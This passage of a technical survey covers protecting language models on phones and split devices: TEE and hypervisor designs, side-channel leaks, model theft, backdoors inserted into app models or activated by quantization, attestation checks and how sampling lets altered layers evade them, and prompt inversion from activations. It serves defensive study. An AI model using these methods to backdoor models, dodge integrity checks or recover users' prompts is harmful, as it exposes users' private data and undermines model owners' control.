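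Every memory access passes through two translations. The operating system translates an app's address into an intermediate address, and the hypervisor translates that into a physical one. The hypervisor gives Android no translation that leads to the model's pages, so even an attacker who fully controls Android can't read them. The hypervisor protects memory page by page, and the protected pages can be anywhere in memory.

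The NPU needs separate protection because it bypasses the processor's address translation when it reads memory. An IOMMU translates and checks addresses for such devices. ASGARD puts every IOMMU under the hypervisor's control and connects the NPU to one virtual machine at a time. The manufacturer's NPU driver can then run unchanged inside that virtual machine. The hypervisor resets the NPU at each handover so that no data is left in it for the next virtual machine.

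Most of ASGARD's slowdown comes from interruptions. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it signals the processor to take over. Android receives such signals first, so each one forces the processor to leave the virtual machine and come back. Moon and colleagues reduce these exits by grouping unsupported operations that don't depend on each other. For a small text generator, this cut the exits from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 34% to 3%. The method needs parallel branches, and most large language models are closer to one long chain, so it may help them less.

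| | TZ-LLM | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|
| Test hardware | Orange Pi 5 Plus (RK3588) | Board with the related RK3588S |
| Models | Four language models, 1.0–7.9 GB | Six small image and text networks |
| Slowdown | 5–28% for the first token, 1–5% for later ones | From 1% faster to 6% slower |
| Protected memory | Up to about 8.4 GB while answering | 512 MB for the virtual machine |
| Trusted code | Secure operating system (17,000 lines), NPU driver (1,000 lines), the llama.cpp inference software and an encryption library | Hypervisor (about 14,000 lines), a 17.4 MB virtual machine image and the existing secure world |

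ASGARD's lower slowdown doesn't make it the better choice for a language model. Llama-3-8B needs hundreds of times as much memory as the networks ASGARD was tested on, and the team timed only a single step of text generation. In a separate test on an image classifier, ASGARD was 4.3 times as fast as a simulated version of ShadowNet, one of the systems that disguise their weights.

Wang, Shi and colleagues considered using a hypervisor but decided against it. In their tests, the second address translation slowed Geekbench by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. That slowdown would last as long as the protection was on, whereas TZ-LLM slows other apps mainly while it loads.

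### What a phone maker would have to change

An app developer can't install either system, because both reach into software that only the phone maker controls.

To adopt TZ-LLM, a phone maker would add about 110 lines of code to the secure world's operating system and 364 to Linux, install the inference software as a trusted app, and write a small secure driver for the phone's NPU. The chip must also allow software to move the NPU between the secure and normal worlds while the phone is running. The team examined an open-source driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could extract a similar small driver from it, but they didn't build one.

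ASGARD doesn't change the phone's most privileged firmware or the NPU driver, but the phone's maker would have to extend the hypervisor to control the IOMMUs and reset the NPU. Moon and colleagues examined how this could be done on Google's Pixel 6, without porting the system to it. Controlling the IOMMUs looked feasible. Resetting the NPU was harder because only the secure world can do it on the Pixel, so the hypervisor would need extra code to send the request and would have to wait for the reply.

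ASGARD's virtual machine also starts only if the phone is in its factory-locked state, so owners who unlock their phones to install a different operating system could no longer use the protected model.

TZ-LLM and ASGARD both leave side channels out of their threat models, and both create some small ones. TZ-LLM exposes to Linux the size of each block of weights and how long each secure NPU job takes. ASGARD exposes to Android when the NPU signals. An attacker might work out a model's architecture from this information, though probably not its weights. Other leaks reveal more, but researchers have shown only one of them on phones.

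### Shown on phones: data left in graphics chips

A graphics chip has a little fast local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB per compute unit, where programs keep numbers they are about to reuse. In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* disclosed that many chips didn't clear this memory between programs. An app with no special permissions could read what another app had left there, using fewer than ten lines of attack code.

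The security company tested 11 devices from seven chip vendors. One program filled the local memory with a known number, and a second program looked for it. The second program found the number on chips from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, including in iPhones, and Google found the same fault in some chips from Imagination. The attack was limited on phones because a malicious app in the background usually couldn't use the graphics chip while another app was in front. It worked when the two apps ran side by side, or when the user switched quickly from the victim app to the malicious one.

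Trail of Bits also used the fault to eavesdrop on a chatbot, but on a desktop graphics card, an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The attack had two stages:

1. The listener collected about 80 MB of leftover weights from a 7-billion-weight model. That was far from the whole model, but enough to recognise which public model it was and download a copy.
2. For each token, the listener then stole the numbers entering the model's last layer, which take up only about 4 KB. Multiplying them by the last layer's public weights gave the token that the victim saw.

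The recovered text was close to the original, with some repeated, missing or slightly wrong words. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers had replaced one of the chatbot software's multiplication routines with their own, which kept the whole 4 KB in local memory. The phone experiments showed that data leaks between apps, but only the desktop experiment showed that someone can reconstruct a conversation from it.

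Apple fixed the fault in its A17 and M3 chips. An older iPad also appeared to have received a patch by January 2024, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip had not. Qualcomm released new firmware for some devices, Imagination fixed its driver, and AMD was still working on a plan. To prevent the leak, the chip has to finish a program and wipe its memory as a single step. One AMD driver already wiped the memory, but as a separate job in the chip's queue, so a listener could run just before the wipe and read the memory.

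The same kind of fault could undermine a shared NPU. ASGARD guards against it by resetting the NPU, and also disables an optional block of NPU memory that might have kept data. TZ-LLM's published handover steps don't include a reset. That may be harmless on this chip, but a phone maker would need to check.

### Shown on a Raspberry Pi: electromagnetic leaks

A working processor gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it handles. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) used these signals to recover words from Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, running on a Raspberry Pi 5. The board's processor cores are the same type as the fast cores in the TZ-LLM tests.

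They placed a small magnetic probe on the underside of the circuit board, directly behind the processor, and connected it to an oscilloscope with a bandwidth of 4 GHz. The distance to the processor was therefore close to zero, and they report no measurements through a case or from further away.

The attack focuses on the last step of producing a token. The model has by then condensed everything it has read into a hidden state $h$ of 2,048 numbers. It multiplies these by a table $W$ to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

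$$z = Wh$$

This multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds on the board and happens the same way for every token, so it gives the attacker a long, regular signal. The team recorded it 120,750 times while the model produced 50 health and privacy words such as "cancer" and "depression", or 2,415 recordings per word. They used 70% of the recordings for training and the rest for validation and testing.

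Networks trained on the raw signal were right 5% to 7% of the time, little better than guessing. Converting each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time, let an image classifier choose the right word out of 50 in 97.2% of tests. With only 250 recordings per word, its accuracy was 89.0%.

A second version of the attack estimates $h$ from the signal and multiplies it by the model's public table, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the 50 training words, it ranked the right token first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words it hadn't trained on, the best variant put the right token in its top 100 in 67.0% of tests, but almost never in the top five. An eavesdropper might learn that the conversation is about medicine without being able to read it.

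Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to recover the prompt, since the hidden state contains traces of everything the model has read. They ran about 2.7 million prompts through a copy of the model and used about 95% of the results to train another network to turn hidden states back into text. Using the electromagnetic signals, this network produced prompts containing the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one keyword, which the model then produced, so these prompts were much easier to recover than a paragraph about somebody's symptoms would be.

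Other conditions also made the attack easier. The processor ran at a fixed 1,500 MHz, whereas a phone's processor changes speed constantly, and a hardware signal marked the start of each multiplication in the recordings. The team thinks an attacker could manage without either condition by using pattern matching and better equipment. A phone may also run the model on its NPU or graphics chip, which this experiment didn't cover.

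In principle, TrustZone would not stop the attack, because isolation doesn't change the arithmetic or the signals it gives off. Metal shielding would weaken the signals, and software could do the multiplications in a random order so that recordings no longer line up. This attack threatens the user and comes from somebody with physical access to the device, but a device's owner could use similar methods to steal the model itself. Alhalawani and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BarraCUDA, that recovered an image network's weights from the emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Nano board. Wang, Shi and colleagues knew of no public case in which someone had used a side channel to recover the weights of a language model on a device.

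### Shown on server processors: encrypted memory that repeats

TEEs on server processors encrypt everything they write to memory. To keep this fast, many use deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. For a value $m$ at address $a$, the ciphertext is

$$c = E\bigl(m \oplus T(a)\bigr) \oplus T(a)$$

where $E$ is the cipher and $T(a)$ is a mask that depends only on the address. Suppose a network writes 0 to some address, then 0 again, then 0.7. The ciphertext stays the same after the second write and changes after the third. Whoever runs the machine can't decrypt any of it, but can see which writes repeated the previous value. Neural networks repeat values often, partly because a common non-linear step turns every negative number into zero.

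In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used these repeats to steal models. The attacker first trains many small networks on simple tasks and records the pattern of repeats as each one runs. The attacker then trains a generator network that takes a pattern and produces weights for a surrogate that can do the same task. Finally, the attacker records the victim's pattern and feeds it to the generator. The resulting surrogate does a similar job to the victim with different weights, and the attacker never has to query the victim.

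For chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, one recorded run of a ResNet was enough to produce copies with 86% to 89% accuracy, compared with 90% to 95% for the originals. For pictures in ten classes, the attacker needs at least ten runs, one for each class. Simple copies of a ResNet then reached only 68% to 73% accuracy, but this rose to 91% to 94% when 21 generated versions voted on each answer.

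The recordings for most of these networks came from a simulation, because the tool for tracking individual writes didn't work with the latest AMD firmware. For the largest network, a vision transformer, the team used an existing tool for AMD machines and recovered only the attention layers. They did not attack a large language model.

*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, targets the user's data. The attack turns the pattern of repeats into a rough picture, then fills in the missing detail using what such pictures usually look like. It aims for an image that looks the same to a person, so individual pixels may be wrong. Across 13 networks and more than 100 settings, with photographs and video as inputs, the success rate was above 90% about half the time. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's structure or weights.

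Both attacks target AMD's SEV, which protects virtual machines on servers. On SEV, the host's software can read the ciphertext directly. According to Yuan and colleagues, Intel's TDX, Intel's SGX on Ice Lake server processors and Arm's CCA also use deterministic encryption. An attacker could in principle exploit this on any of them by tapping the wires between the processor and its memory, but neither paper demonstrates it.

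TrustZone phones don't have this leak, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. Someone who tapped a phone's memory wires while TZ-LLM was running could read the weights in plaintext. ASGARD has the same gap, which Moon and colleagues hope to close with Arm's CCA. CCA encrypts memory but had not reached real hardware when they wrote. It would hide the weights from anyone tapping the wires, though the repeats could still be visible.

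## Tampering with a model piece, and how to detect it

Tampering can make a model give wrong answers even if the model stays secret. TZ-LLM guards against this by checking the weights as it loads them, but most split models leave some pieces exposed, and an attacker may be able to change those without reading the secret ones.

### Adding a branch to an app's model

The easiest piece to change is a model file inside an app. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) showed in *DeepPayload* how to add a backdoor to such a file without retraining the model or having its training data. A backdoored model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, an intruder who carries the trigger could walk past a security camera without setting off the alarm.

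The DeepPayload software unpacks the model into a graph of operations and adds a second path from the input to the output. On this path, a small network estimates the probability $p$ that the trigger is in the picture. Neural networks have no "if" statement, so the attacker builds one from ordinary arithmetic:

$$m = \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\max(0,\; p - 0.5)\bigr), \qquad y = m\,y_{\text{attacker}} + (1 - m)\,y_{\text{normal}}$$

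If $p$ is 0.8, then $m$ is 1 and the attacker's answer comes out. If $p$ is 0.2, then $m$ is 0 and the model's own answer passes through unchanged. (The code printed in the paper leaves out the subtraction of 0.5, so as written it would react to any probability above zero.)

The trigger detector has only 30,625 weights. To train it, the team took five photos of a trigger and pasted them into about 13,000 ordinary pictures at random sizes, angles and brightnesses. They then asked 30 people to take photos with and without three different triggers:

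| Trigger | Trigger photos that set off the backdoor | All photos classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 81.0% |

The abstract gives a success rate of 93.5%, but that figure also counts photos in which the detector correctly found no trigger. An attacker holding up the icon would have succeeded 89.3% of the time.

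With the icon as the trigger, the backdoor lowered the accuracy of five standard image classifiers by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and added at most 1.3 milliseconds per picture. The team measured this on a server, so the delay on a phone could be longer.

They also tried the attack on 116 Android apps that contained TensorFlow or TFLite models. It worked on 54 of them (47%), meaning that the app still ran normally with the altered model inside. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that resist repackaging, for instance by checking the developer's signature when they start. In the other 28, the software didn't support the model's file format, input or number type, which an attacker could fix with more programming. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up with *MalModel*, which hid the payload among the model's own parameters and successfully attacked 41% of apps with on-device models.

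To harm someone else, the attacker has to get the altered model onto that person's phone, for example by persuading them to install a modified app or by intercepting a model that the app downloads after installation. Encrypting the stored file makes the swap harder, at least until the attacker finds the key.

### Changing weights and sending false activations

Anyone who compares the model's structure with the original can see an added branch. TYPHON, an attack published in 2026, keeps the structure and changes some weights. Phone software normally loads models as read-only and can't compute gradients for them, so TYPHON rebuilds the model in a writable form, then calculates malicious weights without training. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, TYPHON can degrade a model or give it a backdoor while keeping it useful on ordinary inputs.

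The survey has the same first author as TYPHON and gives no success rates, so it is little help in judging how well the attack works. The first step, lifting the model's read-only restriction, seems realistic because THEMIS, the watermarking tool that Huang and colleagues released in 2025, also does this to models taken from apps. Finding the weights that matter among millions is harder. An attacker may not need many, since flipping the signs of two weights can destroy the accuracy of ResNet-50.

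When the pieces run on different machines, a dishonest participant can tamper without changing any file. Suppose one machine runs layers 11 to 20 of a language model. It could discard the activations it receives and send on others that it computed from a different prompt. The next machine would receive only a list of numbers of the expected length, and the model's output would answer the different prompt.

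Researchers seem to have described this attack on split inference but not demonstrated it on phones. Huang and colleagues' survey lists no example, but it covers only models that run on a single phone. The closest result is the earlier simulation in which an untrusted chip got past SOTER's integrity checks.

### Checking a multiplication with one random vector

A TEE can check a graphics chip's matrix multiplications with far less work than doing them itself, so using the chip still saves the TEE work. Freivalds published a simple test for this in the 1970s, and Tramèr and Boneh built a system called Slalom around it in 2018. In Slalom, the TEE gives the multiplications to an untrusted graphics chip, checks the results and does the non-linear steps itself.

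Suppose the chip returns a table $C$ and claims that it equals $AB$. The TEE picks a random vector $r$ and checks whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let $r$ be (3, 1). Then $Br$ is (21, 29), and multiplying that by $A$ gives (79, 179). The other side, $Cr$, is also (79, 179), so the answer passes.

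If the chip returns (44, 49) as the bottom row, $Cr$ becomes (79, 181), which doesn't match, so the TEE rejects the answer. But if $r$ had been (2, 2), both sides would have been (82, 186). The two errors, +1 and −1, cancel whenever both numbers in $r$ are the same. If the TEE draws each number from 0 to 9, the test misses this error for 10 of the 100 possible pairs.

That is also the worst case for any wrong answer. For any wrong entry in $C$, once the other numbers in $r$ are fixed, at most one value of the number that multiplies this entry can make the errors cancel. If the TEE draws from a million values instead of ten, the chance of missing an error is at most one in a million. A second test with a new vector reduces this bound to one in a trillion.

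Multiplying two tables with 768 rows and 768 columns by the usual method takes $768^3$, or about 453 million, individual multiplications. The test multiplies a table by a vector three times, which takes about 1.8 million individual multiplications, or 256 times fewer.

A language model writing one token at a time multiplies only one row of activations per layer, so computing $Br$ would take as much work as the layer itself. But $B$ holds the layer's fixed weights, so the TEE can compute $Br$ once in advance and keep it. Each check then takes 1,536 multiplications instead of 589,824. Reusing $r$ is safe as long as $r$ stays inside the TEE, whereas SOTER has to send its test inputs to the chip it is testing. The TEE should also stop after a failed check, since an attacker might gradually learn about $r$ through repeated attempts.

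The test needs exact arithmetic because rounding errors would make correct results fail, so Slalom converts the numbers to integers and computes modulo a prime.

If the TEE computed $Br$ from the genuine weights, the test also catches a chip that has switched to altered ones. The test is harder to use against false activations from another machine, because a phone would need the inputs and outputs of every multiplication it wanted to check, and sending them over the network could take longer than running the model.

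### Proving which program ran on a microcontroller

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, in *VECODI* (June 2026), consider checks like Slalom's potentially too demanding for devices with little power. Their system runs on the cheap microcontrollers found in sensors. The secure world makes sure that an approved program runs from start to finish without interference and then signs the answer, without checking the arithmetic.

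The secure world holds the device's signing key, the key for the private part of the model, a hash that identifies the approved program and model, and a count of how often the user has run it. The program, which reads the sensor and runs the model, stays in ordinary memory. This keeps the code in the secure world to 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 if it included the inference software.

1. The secure world hashes the program and model and compares the result with the approved hash. It then locks the memory they occupy and decrypts the private part of the model.
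2. A user sends a signed request. The secure world checks the signature and makes sure that the user has not reached the limit set by the model's provider.
3. The secure world turns off interrupts, so that nothing else can run on the chip's only core, and unlocks the memory.
4. The program reads the sensor, runs the model and returns an answer.
5. The secure world locks the memory again. It signs the answer together with the identity of the program and model and the number of the request.

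For example, a hospital that receives a reading from a patient's heart monitor could use the signature to confirm, without needing the patient's heart trace, that this device produced the reading with the approved model and that nobody is replaying an old result. If somebody had added a DeepPayload branch after the provider approved the model, the hash in step 1 would no longer match.

Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board with 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. The model was a 76 KB image classifier, too big for the secure memory. Each inference took 1,161 milliseconds, of which protection took 0.83, or 0.07%. That excludes 230 milliseconds for creating the signature, on the grounds that any system that authenticates its answers needs one. Compared with an unprotected device that signs nothing, the overhead is about 20%.

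The team also tried to read the protected memory, change the program, replay an old request and exceed the usage limit. The board blocked every attempt, but the team tried each kind of attack only once.

VECODI would not transfer directly to a phone. While the program runs, its memory is accessible to the normal world, and turning off interrupts protects it only because the chip has a single core. On a phone, another core could read the memory. Turning off interrupts also leaves the microcontroller unresponsive to anything else for more than a second.

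The signature does not protect against bugs in the program that the provider approved. Such a bug could still produce false answers or leak the model, though it could not damage the secure world. The signature also covers only what happens after the sensor captures its input, so a camera pointed at a printed photograph would still produce a valid proof.

The test also kept only the classifier's last three layers secret. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, this kind of split failed against thieves who had a public model. The usage limit might stop such a thief, but it would have to be low, because that attack needed only a few hundred queries.

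### Sampling the layers of a language model

Checking a 76 KB model takes a fraction of a second, but a language model takes up gigabytes, so *AttestLLM* describes a system that checks a few randomly chosen layers at a time. It protects the phone's maker against attackers in the supply chain, such as a reseller who replaces the preinstalled model with an unapproved one.

Before shipping, the maker hides a watermark in every layer, about 20 bits on average. This means adjusting the layer's weights slightly so that a secret test input $A$ produces a secret string of bits $B$:

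$$\min_{M',\,P}\; \bigl|P\,M'(A) - B\bigr| + \alpha\,\lVert M' - M \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the original layer, $M'$ is the watermarked layer, and $P$ is a secret table that turns the layer's output into bits. The second term keeps the new weights close to the old ones, so the model works almost as well as before.

The model runs in the phone's ordinary memory. After every 100 tokens, a protected virtual machine copies in a few randomly chosen layers, runs them on the secret inputs and reads the watermark bits. If any bit is wrong, the system stops the model. Across six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, every watermarked layer passed this check and every layer of the unwatermarked originals failed.

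If an attacker has changed $t$ of a model's $n$ layers and each check samples $k$, the chance of passing $r$ checks is

$$P_{\text{evade}} = \left(\binom{n-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right)^{r}$$

For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the system samples four at a time. The paper works out the case of four changed layers, and the same formula gives the other two rows:

| Layers changed | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing ten (1,000 tokens) |
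|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 79% | 9% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.7% |

Sampling therefore works well against someone who replaces the whole model, as a reseller might, but much less well against a backdoor that needs only one changed layer and a short answer.

The formula also assumes that any change to a layer breaks its watermark. The team retrained four layers of Llama3-8B, all of which failed the check, but did not test an attack like TYPHON that changes only selected weights. Such a change might leave all 20 or so bits intact, whereas comparing a hash, as VECODI does, would reveal even a single altered weight.

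The tests ran on an eight-core Arm board with 16 GB of memory and Android 13. The checks made each token take 8% to 9% longer and use about 7% more energy. Running the whole model in protected memory, one segment at a time, made each token take 473% to 626% longer.

A phone could keep the approved model just to pass the checks and run a different one for the user. To prevent this, AttestLLM's hypervisor monitors the memory pages that belong to the running model, but it relies on Android to identify them, so AttestLLM has to assume that Android is not compromised. An attacker who controlled Android, as most of the designs in earlier sections assume, could presumably point the hypervisor to the wrong pages.

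### Models that were malicious before approval

Slalom, VECODI and AttestLLM all depend on a model that somebody has already approved, and that model may be bad. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues (2023) in which a backdoor lies dormant while a model's weights are stored at full precision. It becomes active when a developer rounds the weights to 8 bits, a routine step in preparing a model for phones.

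A developer could download such a model, test the full-precision version, find nothing wrong and then convert it for release. The backdoor would still work, even though the graphics chip would multiply the weights correctly, the microcontroller would sign the answer, and a watermark added to the converted model could match.

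## Recovering prompts from a language model split across devices

A machine that runs its share of a split model honestly can still keep a copy of every activation it receives. Designers have often treated this as harmless because the photo or question stays on the phone and the server receives only a list of numbers. As recently as February 2026, Cunningham called the activations abstract geometric objects and wrote that recovering the input from them was infeasible without the model's embedding tables, which turn tokens into numbers.

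### Pictures first

He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, showed that a participant in a split image classifier could reconstruct the pictures. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, describes this as the first systematic study of the problem. It covered three kinds of attacker:

- An attacker who has the weights of the user's layers starts with an arbitrary picture and adjusts it until its activations match the recorded ones.
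- An attacker who can only send pictures through those layers collects pairs of pictures and activations, and trains a second network to turn activations back into pictures.
- An attacker who can do neither builds an approximate copy of the user's layers first.

With the weights, the attacker looks for the picture $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here $f(x_0)$ is the recorded activation of the real picture. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Many garbled pictures produce nearly the same activations as the real one. Real photographs have large smooth areas, so the TV term steers the search away from the garbled ones.

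The survey also lists an attack called DCI, which divides the user's layers into parts and inverts them separately. It needs the weights of those layers and the averages that many image networks store from training. Work on defences now tends to assume a worst-case attacker. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) assumes the attacker has the user's layers and knows fully what kind of pictures to expect. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) points out that encrypting the connection doesn't protect against the server, because the server needs readable activations to do its part of the computation.

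### Why text is harder

An attacker recovering an image can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the match improves. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually like this, since there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". However, a language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers from its embedding table, called an embedding. The attacker can adjust those numbers gradually, but has to turn them back into tokens at the end.

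In a 2020 attack, Song and Raghunathan gave every token in the vocabulary an adjustable weight at each position and tried to shift all the weight onto the correct token. The attack worked on small models, but on Llama-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, it recovered 0.4% of the tokens from activations after four layers and none after eight. About 32,000 tokens share the weight at each position, so the gradient for each one is almost zero and the weights barely change.

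That test comes from *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which then presents a much stronger attack.

### A participant who records the activations

Qu and colleagues studied systems such as Petals, where people pool their graphics cards to run a model that none of them could run alone. In their main example, four participants split the 80 layers of Llama-65B, each holding 20 consecutive layers. The user is always the first participant, so the prompt itself never leaves the user's machine.

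The attacker is the fourth participant, whose machine receives activations that have passed through 60 layers. It runs its own 20 layers correctly and saves a copy of the activations it received. The model is public, so the attacker has the weights of all 80 layers and can analyze the copy at any time afterwards. A model split between a phone and a server is the same arrangement with two participants.

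**Searching over embeddings.** The attacker starts with random embeddings $\hat v$, one for each position in the prompt, and adjusts them for 2,000 steps to minimise

$$\lVert F(\hat v) - A \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \min_t \lVert \hat v_i - E(t) \rVert^2$$

$F$ stands for the 60 layers, $A$ for the recorded activations and $E(t)$ for the embedding of token $t$. The first term measures how far the activations produced by the guess are from the recorded ones. The second serves the same purpose as total variation did for pictures. A real prompt consists of tokens, so each guessed embedding should end up close to some entry in the embedding table, and this term penalizes embeddings that are far from every entry.

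**Choosing the tokens.** Replacing each embedding with the nearest token makes many mistakes, so Qu and colleagues work from left to right. At each position, the attacker runs several candidate tokens through the 60 layers, together with the tokens already chosen, and keeps the candidate whose activation is closest to the recording. This works because the activation at any position depends only on that token and the ones before it.

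Suppose a model has three tokens, with cat stored as 2, dog as 5 and bird as 9. Its layers multiply each token's number by 3 and add the previous token's number, if there is one. The prompt "dog cat" produces 15, and then 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. An attacker who has recorded 15 and 11 tries all three tokens in the first position and gets 6 for cat, 15 for dog and 27 for bird, so the first token is dog. The attacker then tries each token after dog and gets 11, 20 and 32, so the second token is cat.

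The attacker tries at most 20 candidate tokens at each position. Trying the whole vocabulary would in theory recover the prompt perfectly, but it would mean running the 60 layers about 32,000 times for each token. Ten of the candidates are the tokens nearest to the embedding from the search, and the other ten are the most likely next words according to a smaller language model, Llama-7B. The second group helps with punctuation and words like "of", which the search easily confuses with other tokens.

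### What the attack recovered

On 150 airline reviews, the attack put the right token in the right position 88.4% of the time. The best of three earlier methods managed 22.8%. Most of the gain disappears without the two improvements:

| Search | Choice of tokens | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | Nearest embedding | 38.5% |
| With the penalty | Nearest embedding | 54.9% |
| Without the penalty | By comparing activations | 65.1% |
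| With the penalty | By comparing activations | 88.4% |

Names were recovered less accurately than the text as a whole, with only 66% of names and other key terms coming back complete. This is roughly what 88.4% accuracy implies, since a three-token name would be recovered intact about 69% of the time if errors were independent. Errors are also more common at the beginning of the text. In one published example, the flight number JP650 came out as "pp250" and the date lost a digit, but almost everything after the first two sentences was correct. The helper model probably helps little at the start because it has few earlier words to use.

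Accuracy was above 90% on medical and legal texts. All the experiments were simulations. Qu and colleagues warned the developers of Petals and of LocalAI, a similar project, 60 days before publishing.

The fourth participant also produces the answer, which itself reveals something about the prompt. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to recover the prompt from the output text alone. On everyday instructions, the earlier methods they compared recovered the exact prompt at most 4.3% of the time. The best of these scored 35 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and the new attack improved on earlier ones by about 5 points on average. Qu and colleagues' attack scored 84 on the airline reviews. The texts and models differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the activations reveal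 far more about the prompt than the answer does.

### Attackers who lack some of the weights

A user might fine-tune the model privately, hoping that strangers can't invert layers they have never seen. Qu and colleagues tested this defense with LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to a frozen public model. Each participant gets only the adapters for its own layers. The attacker first assumes that the missing adapters do nothing and recovers a rough prompt. It then adjusts its estimate of those adapters until the prompt fits the recording better, recovers the prompt again, and repeats the cycle five times.

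On Guanaco-65B, a chatbot built from Llama-65B in this way, token accuracy was 85.4%, only 3 percentage points lower than when every weight was known. Accuracy was about 90% on two fine-tuned models with 30 billion weights. Adapters change a model's behaviour but apparently have little effect on how it turns a prompt into activations.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, go further and assume an attacker who has only the weights for the layers on their own machines. The attacker joins the system as an ordinary user, sends in known sentences, and sees the activations that arrive at those layers. The attacker then uses the pairs of sentences and activations as training data.

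Their method relies on the observation that each activation mainly reflects its own token. They ran the sentences "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and "Look at the cat sitting on the floor" through the first layer of two language models. The activations differed sharply at the animal word and much less at later positions, although those also depend on that word. Activations for the same token therefore form a cluster, and the attacker can train a simple classifier to predict each token from its activation without reconstructing the whole sentence. A mistake in one word then has little effect on the next.

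With unlimited test sentences, the attack was more than 90% accurate, even when the training text came from a different kind of source than the victim's text. With few queries and no suitable text to train on, accuracy was usually above 50%. But Fan and Wang got only 43% with the method on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Its accuracy probably depends a good deal on the model and on how much training data the attacker has collected.

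### Does a deeper cut protect the prompt?

Each layer transforms the activations further, so it seems reasonable to expect that a server receiving them later would learn less. The measurements disagree about how much this helps:

| Study | Model and position of the cut | Attacker has the user's layers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B, after 20 of 80 layers | Yes | 92.0% of tokens correct and in place |
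| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B, after 60 of 80 layers | Yes | 88.4% |
| Fan and Wang | Qwen3-0.6B, after 2 blocks, half the activations deleted | Yes | 99.8% precision |
| Fan and Wang | Qwen3-0.6B, after 7 blocks, half the activations deleted | Yes | 77.7% precision |
| Cunningham | Mistral 7B, after 2 of 32 layers | No | 58.8% of tokens correct |
| Cunningham | Mistral 7B, after 8 of 32 layers | No | 34.8% |

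(A block is one layer of a language model, and precision is the share of recovered tokens that really were in the prompt.)

Splitting a language model at a deeper layer can't by itself hide the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild conditions, two different prompts never produce the same activations in a standard language model. Every layer therefore retains enough information to identify the prompt, though a deeper split can make the prompt harder to find.

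In July, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the very last layer of GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights. Using an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card and prompts of ten tokens, they recovered 66.9% of the prompts without error at their standard settings and 97.5% with a larger search. The abstract attributes the improvement to trying more candidate tokens, but the larger search also used twice as many steps, and doubling the steps alone raised the figure to about 84%. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SipIt, the attack that Nikolaou and colleagues published with their proof, recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 for Słowikowski and Majewski's attack.

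The slower attack mostly failed on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. It recovered technical terms, names and digits almost perfectly because their embeddings are more isolated, so a random password may be easier to steal than an ordinary sentence. The attacker can check whether the attack worked by running the recovered tokens through the model. If they are all correct, the resulting activations match the recorded ones almost exactly. If not, the mismatch grows enormously from the first wrong token onwards.

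In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. Ordinary searches tend to get stuck at that depth, so they restricted theirs to combinations of a limited set of base vectors, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust. The recovered text had an F1 score of 86.88, which combines precision (the share of recovered tokens that were in the original) and recall (the share of original tokens that were recovered). This score is for a single prompt, and it counts the tokens the two texts have in common, which is more lenient than requiring each token to be in the right place. Even so, a reader could easily follow the patient's story from the recovered text.

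Fan and Wang's figures seem to point the other way. Their attack, called ActInv, adjusts all the embeddings at once until the activations match and then picks the nearest tokens. With the cut after five blocks, the recovered prompts were almost perfect for nearly every model they tried, from 0.6 to 30 billion weights. They wanted to see the effect of depth more clearly, so they deleted half of the activations before the attack, which produced these results for Qwen3-0.6B:

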